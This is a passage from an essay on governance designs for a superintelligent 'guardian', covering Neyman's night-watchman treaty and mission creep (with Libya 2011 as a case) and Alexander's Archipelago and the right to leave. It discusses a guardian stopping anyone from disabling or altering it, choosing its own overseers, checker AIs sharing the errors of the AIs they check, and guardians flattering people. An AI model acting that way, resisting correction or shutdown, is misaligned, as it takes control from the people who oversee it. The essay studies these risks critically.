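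Dalrymple, writing as davidad, turned this into the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions) in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022). People and AI tools would first build a model of the world that humans could understand, then define a set of features of possible futures in the model. Each feature scores zero when nothing bad of its kind happens and a negative number when something does. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features that humans can understand, that existing science can keep close to zero, and that makes humanity's survival very likely if all of them stay there. Similarly, you don't need to understand music to know that your hearing is safe below 80 decibels. An AI would search for a plan, and a checking program would prove limits on how badly the plan could go within the model.

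His Twitter sketch also gave the guardian the goal of raising the lowest score of any citizen. A citizen scores zero if nobody has violated their boundaries and they have a baseline share of natural resources, and below zero otherwise. Nobody can score above zero, so the guardian has no reason to meddle with people who are already secure, even to improve their lives.

This goal can widen a narrow mandate. Suppose that one citizen lives in a town under shellfire and scores −9, another keeps getting burgled and scores −2, and a third scores zero. At first only the shelling counts. Once the guardian has stopped it, the lowest score is −2, so the guardian would move from war to petty crime without anybody changing its instructions. A designer could prevent this by counting only large violations, but would then have to define "large".

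A guardian that protected only boundaries would also protect too little in some cases and too much in others. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, an online exchange, Dalrymple agreed that a guardian would need separate rules for clean air, clean water and a small number of other things. He also gave the example of a cancer patient who consents to surgery, which an overzealous protector of skin would prevent. To allow the operation, the guardian would need what Critch calls boundary protocols, which cover consent, but Dalrymple did not yet see how to fill in their mathematical details. A reader raised harder questions, such as when a fetus acquires its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one.

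Another reader, commenting on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation without it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The reply was that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and therefore a violation. That is reasonable, but it requires the guardian to enforce agreements as well as protect people's bodies.

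The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave Dalrymple about £50 million over three years to work on his wider safety plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI had improved faster than he expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and build general tools for mathematical proof instead. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and air traffic control. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. A firewall is one of Critch's boundaries, and it is easy to specify because its owner can say exactly what may pass through, which nobody can do as exactly for a disputed national border.

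### Neyman's treaty

Neyman proposed the night watchman as the centrepiece of a treaty to avert a race between the United States and China, which he pictures going through the transition to superintelligence in a year or two. He expects the arrival of superintelligence to be dangerous even if the technology is aligned. If many people have powerful AIs, a small group could release an engineered disease. If only one or two countries do, a country that is falling behind might start a nuclear war to avoid losing for good. Neyman wrote his proposal at the end of a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation, and learned only afterwards that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had discussed a very similar idea under almost the same name.

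The major powers would first agree on a published specification of the watchman's duties. Neyman compares it to a model spec, the document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave. Each power would then need enough access to check that the developers had trained the AI on the agreed text and had not given it a hidden back door. He suspects the real process might be about half as trustworthy, with the powers mostly but not entirely confident in it.

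Neyman expects the watchman to enforce the peace mostly by warning people. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. National governments would still handle single murders and small disputes. The watchman would let countries form a world government later, provided nobody forced them into it.

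No specification could foresee everything, so Neyman suggests a process for settling ambiguities, modelled on how courts interpret statutes. A panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI help could decide. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate an agreed panel and follow its verdict, or do what the powers would agree to in a fair bargain weighted by their relative power. The powers could also amend the watchman's duties or retire it, but Neyman thinks this should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. He would not name the United States or China in the specification, because in a hundred years they may no longer matter much.

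In principle, humans could change the framework or end it, whereas they could change or end the Sysop only by persuading it. But this power belongs to governments. A resident of the hypothetical town with three rules would share in it only if her country counted as a major power and her government listened to her. Consensus would also be hard to reach. If five powers each had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a sensible change, and they decided independently, all five would agree about 33 per cent of the time. With ten powers, the figure falls to 11 per cent. A single government could stop the others from widening the mandate, but also from narrowing it or shutting the watchman down. Someone would also have to decide which countries were major powers when the question came up, and if the watchman decided, it would be choosing its own overseers.

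Neyman is optimistic that the powers could reach a compromise, and he cites the US Constitution, whose authors disagreed about the slave trade and about how to represent large and small states. They compromised on both because nearly any union was better than none. But the precedent is less reassuring for people excluded from the negotiations, since the compromise protected the slave trade from a federal ban until 1808 and no enslaved person had a vote on it.

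### From one duty to seven

Neyman can state the watchman's purpose in one sentence, but he lists its duties under seven headings. The first is keeping the peace, which includes preventing invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. Each of the other six follows from it.

The watchman's next duty is surveillance, because it must detect an attack in advance to prevent it. Neyman wants this surveillance to be minimally intrusive. Columns of tanks are easy to spot, but one person can grow a virus in a small laboratory, and he guesses that watching for this would be trickier but not very hard. The greatest threat to the peace would then be another superintelligence, so the watchman must either block the training of rivals or audit them closely, perhaps overseeing the whole training process. Countries might resent this limit on their own AIs. To raise the limit safely, the watchman would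 keep improving itself, and Neyman would let it earn money in the world economy to pay for this. Its role would then include regulating the AI industry and running a business. It must also stop anyone from disabling it or altering its aims outside the agreed procedure.

The other three duties deal with problems that a lasting peace could make worse. One is to block premature claims to space. Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. He argues that nobody should honour that treaty today, because its signatories could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were trading. One commenter thought this duty unnecessary, since other countries would ignore such a claim, as they largely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them.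 But England and France could ignore Tordesillas because they were free to send ships and fight. If the watchman treated a challenge to a claim as aggression, the first claim would stand, so the watchman's ban on war gives it a reason to police claims.

The same reasoning leads to a duty to prevent lock-in, in which a group makes its rule or values permanent. One example is a dictatorship that uses AI to enforce its power. Without a watchman, a neighbour might overthrow it, but the watchman would protect it from invasion. The last duty is to prevent underhanded negotiation. In Neyman's example, the United States should not be able to threaten to publish a lot of drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Countries that cannot fight put more pressure on one another in negotiations. Another commenter pointed out that war is the last resort behind today's diplomacy, so if the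 watchman bans it, a great deal depends on what happens when talks fail. On Earth the fallback could be existing property rights without war. Nobody owns anything in space, so the drafters would have to settle in advance some of the questions that Neyman hoped to leave until later.

These duties require very different kinds of judgement. Most observers can recognise an invasion because it is a physical event, but calling a threat underhanded is a moral judgement. A commenter noted that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. He expected governments to refuse the whole scheme over such additions.

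Neyman was trying to keep the mandate small, but he ended up with seven duties and had good reasons for every addition. His list is better evidence of how hard it is to stop at one duty than of mission creep in the strict sense, since the powers would agree to all seven at the start.

### Taiwan, a massacre and propaganda

Neyman says the watchman would ideally prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but he thinks the treaty might need an explicit exception to get China to sign, which he would find sad. A commenter asked what would happen if China sent police officers to arrest people there. Whether this is an invasion or ordinary policing depends on whether Taiwan is part of China, which is disputed, so the watchman would be taking a side whether it stopped the police or let them land. Neyman's fallback plan has an American watchman and a Chinese one, each overseeing the other country and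 its side of the world, and he acknowledges that it leaves such disagreements unresolved.

The same commenter asked about a state that begins to massacre a regional ethnic group, and the group then tries to secede. Genocide falls under the watchman's first duty, so it should act. But if it disarms the army in that region, the government can no longer rule there, and the secession has succeeded in practice. If it leaves the government in control, it will have to spend years monitoring how officials treat the survivors. If it does nothing, the result could be worse than having no watchman, because the ban on invasion would stop neighbouring countries from rescuing the group. The watchman would also need a threshold at which killings stop being a national matter, and a government that knew the threshold could stay just below it.

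Policing propaganda would widen the mandate further. One reader imagined the United States or China directing a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. The watchman could prevent this, but the reader thought the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence was more ambiguous than anything else on Neyman's list. A watchman that drew the line slightly wrong might make its mistake permanent. To police this kind of influence, the watchman would have to judge what people publish and read. But if it left propaganda alone, one country could take control of another without sending soldiers.

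### Why preventing harm widens a mandate

A guardian that could easily have stopped a massacre cannot claim, as weak governments can, that it lacked the means. People will regard whatever it permits as something it chose to permit, and they will press for a new rule or a broader reading of an old one.

A guardian needs new information to enforce each new rule. A court can wait until after a crime, but a guardian that has to prevent a catastrophe must act beforehand, on evidence of what people intend. It therefore starts by watching armies, goes on to laboratories, and may end up watching private messages. The people it blocks will turn to the nearest thing it still allows, which makes the existing rules look incomplete. For example, a government that cannot send an army to Taiwan may send police, or try propaganda if police are blocked too.

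Even if an aligned AI did not care about blame or want a larger role, the governments that wrote its specification would care, and they could respond by seeking an amendment or a new interpretation. Under Neyman's plan, an amendment needs consensus, while an interpretation needs only a ruling by a panel, or by a simulation of one, so most of the pressure would be for new interpretations. American courts, which are Neyman's model, have expanded government powers in this way. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states extended to wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals, although the relevant words of the Constitution had not changed.

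Governments also have reasons to keep a guardian weak. One commenter doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and countries that guard their own sovereignty would often vote against reading the mandate broadly. A watchman might therefore do too little because powerful members protect themselves and their friends, as often happens in the UN Security Council. The mandate can also be too broad and too narrow at once, expanding against weak countries while staying narrow for strong ones.

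### Libya, 2011

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 on Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were fighting a rebellion. According to the United Nations (2011), ten members voted for it and none against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution banned flights over Libya and authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, including those in the city of Benghazi. It ruled out a foreign occupation force of any kind. Air strikes began two days later and continued until the end of October, by which time the government had fallen and rebels had killed Gaddafi.

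The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee later investigated Britain's part in the campaign. In its *Oral evidence*, the chair asked Lord Richards, who had led the British armed forces at the time, whether Britain had been indifferent to who won the war as long as civilians were safe. Richards thought this might have been the view initially, but that one aim had "morphed almost ineluctably" into the other. People realised, he said, that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Gaddafi and his regime.

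The committee published its report on 14 September 2016, according to the UK Parliament's *Libya* inquiry page. It concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of regime change, and that if the urgent aim had been to protect Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours. The government disagreed in its response that November. IBTimes UK's *UK intervention in Libya 'saved lives and weakened Isis'* quotes it as saying that the objective of protecting civilians and promoting stability in Libya "remained clear at all times". Promoting stability is a much larger undertaking than protecting civilians from attack, so even in its denial the government described a wider aim than the one for which the Council had authorised force.

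The mandate in Resolution 1973 expanded without amendment, on the reasoning that if a regime endangers civilians, removing it protects them. A guardian with the best intentions could reason the same way about a state that massacres a minority. The coalition never occupied Libya, so the resolution's flat prohibition on occupation held even as its general purpose of protecting civilians was interpreted more broadly. That is some evidence for writing a guardian's limits as a list of things it may not do.

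The Libyan case has serious limits as evidence about an AI. Some of the governments involved may have wanted Gaddafi gone from the start and used the resolution as cover, whereas Neyman assumes an AI without hidden aims. The coalition also operated mostly from the air and could not keep the army away from its victims indefinitely. A superintelligence that can destroy weapons without hurting anyone might protect a city for years and leave the government in place. Some interventions also keep to their original aim. In 1991 a coalition with similarly broad authority to use force drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and did not go on to overthrow the government in Baghdad.

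In one way, though, the guardian's position is worse, because it would not leave as the Libyan coalition did. After removing a government, it would still be able to prevent whatever followed, and people would hold it responsible for that too.

### Ways to hold the line

The simplest defence is a fixed, published specification that the AI follows even when the result is terrible. Neyman's transparency requirements would help, since any government could compare the watchman's actions with what the text allowed. One of his readers compared the plan to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, and asked what an AI would add. The reader doubted that it would make promises much easier to keep, because human technology already allows strong commitments and the trouble is that people don't know what they want to commit to. He also doubted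 that powerful states would defer to an impartial judge, since they have rarely done so before. But he thought it might matter a great deal to have an enforcer that would not exploit its position, for instance by using its surveillance for other purposes.

Supporters of a fixed text have to accept that if it omits something terrible, the watchman will not prevent it. Goertzel tried to avoid this by making his Nanny reluctant to change its goals but open-minded about whether it had misread them. He conceded that it might also misread the instruction to be open-minded. Rigid rules prevent both drift and correction, and no wording allows correction without also allowing drift.

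Another defence is to give separate tasks to separate systems. In one of Neyman's variations, one AI guards against biological threats, another stops unsafe AI, and another mediates between countries. The system that inspects laboratories would have no authority over borders, so a crisis in Taiwan could not widen its role. He also suggests dividing a single task, with one system deciding what to do, a second checking that the action falls within the mandate, and a third carrying it out. The checker would not have to judge whether an intervention was a good idea, the question that leads people to stretch a mandate.

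One commenter argued that some division of this kind would be necessary. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" have found that training a model on a narrow task can change its character much more broadly. He inferred that a watchman would pick up many values besides keeping the peace, and that no government could trust it to be politically neutral. But if developers train all the systems similarly, a system that checks another's decisions may well share its values and approve its mistakes. Separate systems also leave gaps between their mandates, and after a disaster in one of those gaps, people would want somebody to coordinate the systems.

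Police need a reason to search a house partly because they enforce many laws and might find anything. One commenter proposed a force that looked only for weapons that reproduce themselves, such as engineered viruses. It could search much more widely in exchange for strict secrecy about everything else it found, such as an affair or a trade secret. An AI inspector could keep these secrets more reliably than a human because its memory could be erased after it wrote its report. Another reader replied that people would distrust the promise of secrecy by default, and that once the searches existed, governments would be tempted to use them for other things. He conceded that a transparent enough AI might reduce the problem. Someone else suggested inspections by mutual consent, as between biology laboratories that want to reassure one another, but these do not help if a lone attacker can make the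 weapon cheaply.

Erasing the guardian's memories would do a lot for privacy and make its knowledge much harder to misuse, but it would not stop the list of things worth reporting from growing. An inspector that remembers only viruses this year could remember viruses and banned software next year, with the same access to every building.

An expiry date limits how long a mandate can last, however wide it has become. Goertzel chose 200 years. Davidad suggested that the founding coalition set a limit of some decades, long enough to solve the harder problem of aligning an AI with human values in general but short enough to avoid locking anything in. Under Neyman's rule, the watchman continues unless every major power agrees to end it. If it instead expired after thirty years unless they all agreed to renew it, any one of them could end it by refusing. People who feared being stuck with a bad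 guardian would much prefer that. But engineered viruses and rival superintelligences would still be possible after the mandate expired, and because everyone would know the date, a government that expected a war afterwards could spend the last years of peace preparing for it.

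## The Archipelago: many communities, one enforcing authority and a right to leave

Neyman's night watchman would stop countries from attacking one another and leave each government in charge at home. It would do little for a citizen who hated how her government ran things. Other proposals would let communities make almost any rules they liked and have a central authority ensure that anyone could leave. A person would then not need power over a bad government, because she could leave it.

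The best-known version, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes the enforcing authority a wizard, not an AI.

### Alexander's islands

Alexander describes liberal governments as keeping the peace by letting people do what they like unless they harm somebody. If only violence and theft count as harm, a government can do nothing about a cigarette billboard, even if it persuades people to smoke and they die of it. If indirect effects also count, every group can call whatever it dislikes a harm. One side will want to ban gay marriage to prevent disease, another will want to ban religious schools to prevent hate crimes, and the stronger side will win. Alexander thought that culture does shape how people live, and he wanted people to be able to live in communities that enforce virtue without imposing one group's idea of virtue on everybody.

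His wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any like-minded group big enough to support itself. Religious conservatives start a colony that shows only wholesome films. Others start one with no business regulation, and dieters start one where nobody may leave out an open box of doughnuts. Each colony has a charter, which may establish an absolute monarchy or a direct democracy, and invites only people who agree with it.

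The wizard then creates a united government, or UniGov. Every colony pays towards its army, which stops the colonies from invading each other. UniGov also deals with harm that spreads between colonies. If one colony's carbon emissions threaten the rest, UniGov orders it to stop and sends the army if the colony refuses. UniGov also protects each colony's decision about how much outside media to let in, so nobody may push television on people who want to live without it.

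UniGov's most important job is to protect the right to leave. Anyone can leave a colony by walking into a UniGov embassy and getting a free ticket to another one. If the old colony blocks the way or threatens the person's family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Colonies may turn immigrants away, but UniGov's own capital has to admit everyone. A special tax discourages people from having their children educated in a high-tax colony and then moving to one with lower taxes.

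UniGov already has an army, an environmental regulator, a media border force, embassies and a tax office, and it will also need teachers, although Alexander writes that it does very little and calls it the perfect night-watchman state. There is a good reason for each of these powers, as there is for each of Neyman's seven duties.

### Who enforces the right to leave

Nozick had described much the same arrangement forty years earlier, in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thought no single society could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and concluded that utopia should be a framework in which people try out many communities. Even if there were a single best society, he argued, nobody could work out its design in advance. People would have to found communities, live in them, and change or abandon the ones that went wrong. The communities could ban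 books or share all income equally, although Nozick thought no state could rightly impose such rules on a whole nation.

A central authority would prevent invasions, settle disputes and enforce the right to leave. Nozick set aside the problem of controlling it, because he had "nothing special to add" to what others had written about checks and balances. He would have left the authority's details open to improvement, but he wanted the framework to stay voluntary for good. However, he believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and so sign away the right to leave. If everybody did so, the framework would start working again when the next generation came of age. By contrast, Alexander's UniGov would give people a ticket out as soon as they changed their minds.

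Nozick also saw that it is much more reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike than to tell them to leave one. Someone who has lived there for half a lifetime has friends and roots, and the community may have changed over that time. Nozick suggested that new members put a clause in their contract entitling them to compensation for such changes, and the money could pay for a move. This would not help people born in the community, who never signed a contract.

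The political theorist Chandran Kukathas used the same image in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), eleven years before Alexander, but without an authority at the top. His free society is an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. Andrew Fagan writes in his review of the book, *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, that most political theorists ask what authority ought to do, whereas Kukathas asks who ought to have it. Each person has one fundamental right, to associate with others or leave them. Kukathas also forbids slavery and physical coercion, according to *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021), but outsiders may not otherwise interfere in how a community treats the members who stay. He admits that this leaves children at the mercy of their groups, and that practices as bad as female genital mutilation could continue.

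If such a community stopped a member from leaving, it is unclear who would help. A neighbouring community might, but one strong enough to enforce the right to leave across the whole archipelago would be the kind of superior authority that Kukathas rejects. He had good reason to reject it, because he expected majorities and the powerful to press any state that began as a neutral umpire to put more of their values into its rulings. What it refused to tolerate would then depend on who was strongest.

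### A child in a closed community

The hardest case for all three writers is a child. Alexander's example is a couple who leave a godless world to found a Christian colony and then have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. If she is nine, has never met an outsider, and her parents have taught her that everyone beyond the colony is damned, she has a right to leave but doesn't know there is anywhere to go.

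Kukathas describes Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village who has accepted her life and has never thought of leaving. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from going, even if she doesn't know that she could. Baccarini and Perhat reply with the case of Meliha, who lives as Fatima does but hates it. Nobody is holding her there, but she has never heard of anywhere better, and her ignorance keeps her in the village as effectively as force would.

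Suppose Meliha now learns about other communities. She may not survive the journey to one without help, and if she does, she will have none of the skills she needs to live there, because her community never let her acquire any. Kukathas argues that a person who would lose a lot by leaving is still free. An employer who gives you a raise also gives you more to lose by quitting, and has done you no wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people should lose nothing by leaving. But Meliha's community has made it harder for her to leave by making all her alternatives worse, which an employer doesn't do by improving your job.

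The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that such obstacles fall mostly on women. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, learn early to defer to others, and marry young, sometimes by force. The people who most need the right to leave are then the least able to use it. Leaving can also mean losing their family and religion, which is unthinkable for some women.

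In *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006), Fagan uses research by Sawitri Saharso to describe Hindustani wives in the Netherlands whose husbands abuse them. They have the same legal right to divorce as other women there, but their religion forbids divorce and remarriage, and their parents often will not take them back because of the shame. Fagan distinguishes three kinds of constraint: a rule against doing something, a penalty such as banishment for doing it, and the loss of one's identity. An enforcing authority can strike down a rule and protect people from some penalties, but it can do very little for a woman who has come to see herself, above all, as a wife in that community.

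To give the nine-year-old a real chance of leaving one day, UniGov would need the power:

- to send a teacher into every colony, whether or not the parents agree, and to decide what counts as a fair account of the outside world;
- to set rules for bringing up children and inspect homes, because abuse or a forced marriage at fourteen could ruin her chances before she could use them;
- to keep an embassy within her reach, protect her on the way there and punish anyone who retaliates against her family;
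- to decide how old she must be to leave without her parents' consent, what she may take with her and whether she owes the colony for her education;
- to guarantee her a place to live, with enough money, medical care and schooling to start again;
- to tax everyone to pay for all this.

Alexander gives UniGov most of these powers, including a compulsory class about the other colonies. Nozick raised the questions about debts and belongings but did not answer them. The philosopher Travis Quigley, in *The Case for Place-Based Liberalism*, works out some of the rest for the United States, where he would give towns much more power. He proposes a basic income paid to each individual, so that no wife depends on a head of household, with an allowance for children. He also wants the same basic health care everywhere and a "federal school" that would teach every child for part of the week.

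Even with generous help, some people who want to leave a place stay. In the 1990s, about 4,600 poor families volunteered for an American experiment called Moving to Opportunity, which gave them a chance to leave public housing in high-poverty areas. The experiment offered one group counselling and a housing voucher that they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods. Just under half of that group used the voucher, although they could move without leaving their metropolitan area or changing language.

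Some libertarians think that UniGov needs much less power. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, argues that closed communities have to trade for food and medicine, so they will teach their children useful skills and hear about the outside world from the people they trade with. The post opposes a schools agency because the agency would end up deciding the correct view on contested moral questions. Instead, the post would let adults sue their parents or community leaders for failing to educate them. The worry about the agency is reasonable, but a community can trade through a few trusted men while its girls never meet a buyer, and only those who have already found their way to a court can sue.

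The compulsory class also has a drawback that Alexander does not discuss. The girl's parents founded the colony to bring up children away from outside ideas, and UniGov would overrule them on the matter they care about most. Baccarini and Perhat would require everyone to support children's capacity to choose, and they openly accept that some believers could not then live entirely according to their conscience.

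### Who controls UniGov

The most direct published attack on the essay is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*. The critic first argues that the colonies would not last. Few people like living under their own strict rules when these turn against them, so every quarrel would send somebody off to found a new island, until each had only one or two people. On the other hand, colonies that had to support themselves would need to be large, and people would put up with oppression to keep the goods a large colony produces. These pressures work in opposite directions, so they might well balance at some medium size, which would be harmless.

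The critic's other, more serious charge is that Alexander never says who commands UniGov's army, who chooses its teachers or who writes the lessons. He imagines that citizens are proud of UniGov and pay its taxes gladly, which the critic calls taxation without representation. The critic concludes that the islands hardly matter, because everyone who lives on them depends on decisions made in the capital.

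People who replied to the post defended the essay as a model. One wrote that Alexander was giving readers a way to judge whether a real decision, such as letting California or Texas secede, moves towards an archipelago or away from one, and was not recommending that anyone build it. That is fair, and Alexander himself says the idea does not look practical. But this defence does not settle who controls UniGov, which matters a great deal once somebody proposes to build an archipelago.

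A 2026 blog post, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, defends UniGov by arguing that it has only one task, protecting the right to leave. The post's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. If activists used the agency to promote feminism in Iran, the post argues, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would acquire nuclear weapons without adopting feminism. The post concludes that the more urgently people need a global body, for example to restrict AI research, the more firmly they should limit it to one task.

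That is good advice for anyone designing a guardian, but protecting the right to leave is a much bigger job than it sounds. Protecting it for one nine-year-old takes at least the six powers listed above. The IAEA is also a doubtful precedent for a body that nobody can escape. The post concedes that powerful countries can ignore the agency, and North Korea withdrew from it in 1994. Inspectors have a strong reason to stick to their mandate when governments can expel them, but no colony could expel UniGov.

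### Leaving and complaining

Supporters of the archipelago hope that the right to leave will give people most of the influence they get elsewhere from votes and protests. In Alexander's example, the owners of a factory that loses workers to a communally owned one down the road soon let the remaining workers form a union. Quigley makes the same argument about towns. People with a reasonable alternative have bargaining power, so a local majority has to compromise with those it might lose.

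Hirschman examined this hope in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). His interest began with the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even as they lost customers to lorries. Competition did not improve the railways because the state covered their losses and the customers who would have complained loudest were the first to switch. Hirschman saw a similar danger in schools. If the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to fight for them. What he called loyalty can help, because people attached to an organisation stay longer and complain before they leave.

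In the archipelago, the most confident dissenters would use the free ticket to leave. Those who could not go, such as young children and the women who look after them, would be left with fewer allies. Whether the threat of leaving protects them depends on what the colony's leaders lose when people go. Leaders who run a factory need their workers, but the leaders of a strict sect may be glad to see doubters leave.

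Hirschman also described a market in which every firm's product has the same fault. Dissatisfied customers keep switching brands, and each firm gains about as many as it loses, so none has a reason to fix the fault. He thought customers might do better with a single seller, because they would complain instead of looking for a better brand. The colonies of an archipelago are like these firms, and UniGov's rules are the fault they share.

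Some political theorists think democrats have undervalued the right to leave. Mark Warren, in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), argued that exit is often an easy and effective power for people who have no voice, since they can use it without organising a majority or winning an argument. He wanted it to be as central to the design of democracy as voting, and to work together with it, because officials who can lose clients have a reason to listen to them.

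Robert Taylor made the republican case for a right to leave in *Exit Left* (2017). Republicans have usually tried to prevent domination with constitutions and elections, but Taylor points out that competition can prevent it too. In a perfectly competitive market, no seller can exploit you, because you can buy from another at the same price. He applies this to marriages, jobs and governments, and wants the state to help people leave them. A wife who can afford to leave and a worker who can easily find another job are much less exposed to arbitrary power.

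Taylor makes a strong argument for the archipelago. If people really can leave, the colonies have far less power over them than most states have over their citizens now. But being able to move to another colony does not limit the power of UniGov, which guarantees that choice. On Warren's account, people would need a voice in UniGov all the more because they cannot leave it.

### What people do when they can move

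Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) is the classic economic account of moving as a substitute for voting. Other economists had argued that governments cannot find out how much people want public goods such as parks, because everyone has a reason to understate what they want and let others pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal their preferences when they choose where to live. Somebody who wants good schools and doesn't mind high taxes will move to a town that has both.

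His model works only under strong assumptions. People can move freely, know exactly what each town taxes and provides, and have a great many towns to choose from. Nobody's job ties them to a place, because everyone lives on dividends. Nothing that one town does affects the others. Every town has an ideal size, set perhaps by the capacity of its beach, and tries to attract residents when it is below that size and to keep newcomers out when it is above it.

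UniGov comes close to meeting these assumptions. Its free tickets make moving easy, its classes teach people what the colonies are like, and its ships add to the number of colonies. It also controls spillovers between them. Quigley's basic income would replace the dividends.

Wallace Oates (1969) studied house prices in 53 New Jersey towns and found that they were higher where schools spent more and lower where taxes were higher. When a town raised its property tax without improving its services, prices fell by roughly two-thirds of the value of the extra tax. This supports Tiebout, since buyers were comparing towns' taxes and services. But an owner who moves away to escape the tax still pays much of it through a lower sale price.

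Over the long run, however, other forces have been stronger than sorting. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf (2003) studied American communities between 1850 and 1990, when moving became far cheaper. Towns grew more alike over that period, both in what they spent and in who lived there. If Tiebout's mechanism had been the main one, they should have grown less alike as people sorted themselves.

Rich people can most easily afford to move, but they seldom do. Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) studied the tax records of every American who reported an income of at least a million dollars between 1999 and 2011. About 2.4 per cent of them moved to another state in a typical year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population. Gregory Martin and Steven Webster (2020) studied voters who moved and found that Democrats and Republicans tended to choose different places. But this tendency would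 have to be about five times stronger to explain how far apart the parties' voters live, which suggests that places also change people's politics.

Alexander had similar doubts. Americans can easily move between fifty states, but few do so for political reasons. He asked what would happen "if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came". Quigley thinks part of the reason is that little is at stake locally. In 2021, the federal government collected 64 per cent of American taxes, the states 21 per cent and local governments 15 per cent. Colonies that differed as much as Alexander's would give people much stronger reasons to move, but moving would also be harder, because somebody leaving a religious colony for a libertarian one would have to learn a new way of life.

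### When UniGov is a superintelligence

A superintelligent UniGov could remove many of these obstacles. It could teach a newcomer the local language and customs, find her work and a home, and protect her family from reprisals without burning any cities. It could also make far better lists of colonies than any available today. Evidence of weak sorting among people who must sell a house and find a job to move is therefore a poor guide to how well sorting would work under UniGov.

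A superintelligence would also have much more influence over what people chose. Alexander's compulsory class always lists the capital first among the colonies, which is already a nudge. A superintelligence might be able to predict where each child would go after each possible version of the lesson. If so, it would almost certainly know that its wording would decide where some of them went. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026), a short post that traces the idea through Nozick, Kukathas, Alexander and others, warns that persuasion, seduction and power make consent hard to understand even among humans.

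Alexander's UniGov partly depends on the colonies because they pay for its army. If they all stopped paying, it would eventually have to negotiate. A superintelligence that built its own machines would not need their money or their soldiers. Colonies have to treat people tolerably because they lose something when people leave. The superintelligence's framework would not have this incentive, because it would cover everywhere and would be no poorer even if people could leave.

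In a simplified example, 1,000 people live in five colonies of 200. Each person lives in the colony whose laws suit them best, which gives them 10 points. The laws of their second choice would give them 8. A common rule bans editing the genes of embryos in all five colonies. In each colony, 140 people object to the rule, which lowers each objector's score by 3 points, to 7. The other 60 are glad of it.

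An objector who moved to her second choice would get 8 points for its laws and lose the same 3 for the rule, ending up with 5. So she stays, as does everyone else. Each of the five councils could vote 140 to 60 to repeal the rule, and it would still stand. Nobody would move whether all 1,000 people objected to the rule or none did. An observer who judged the framework by how many people were leaving their colonies would conclude that everyone was content, but in this example that is true only of the local laws.

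### Several frameworks, space, and moves that count as votes

Competition between frameworks might give people back some of this power. In a footnote, Nozick suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and adjust them as they saw how the others fared, though all of them would still share some common framework. Someone has to ensure that people can move between the parts and that the parts don't attack one another. If several guardians did this by agreement, the agreement would bind everyone, including people who moved from one guardian to another. The guardians would also need a reason to care about losing residents. Their makers could supply one, for instance by letting each person who leaves take a share of the guardian's computing power. A guardian that competed for residents might treat them better, or it might just get very good at flattering them.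 A later section discusses whether rival guardians would be safe.

Even people who left for space might not be free of the guardian, which would have two reasons to supervise them. They could create hell polises, which is why Yudkowsky's Sysop would have kept control even of starships, and they could build a superintelligence and send it back. A guardian might let settlers go with a small monitor on board that prevented only these two things. They would then escape most of the framework, which many people would find well worth having. With no monitor, they would be out of the guardian's power altogether. Either way, the people who stayed behind would gain no influence over the guardian, because it would not depend on the settlers.

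A more promising idea is for the guardian to treat migration as a vote. It could suspend one of its rules in a single colony and promise to change the rule everywhere if enough people moved there. Suppose it allows embryo editing in the fifth colony, which everybody living elsewhere ranks second. The 560 people in the other four colonies who oppose the ban now get 8 points if they move and 7 if they stay, so they move. The 60 people in the fifth colony who want the ban lose 3 points by living without it, so they leave for their own second choices. The fifth colony ends up with 700 people and the other four share 300, the same split a referendum would have produced.

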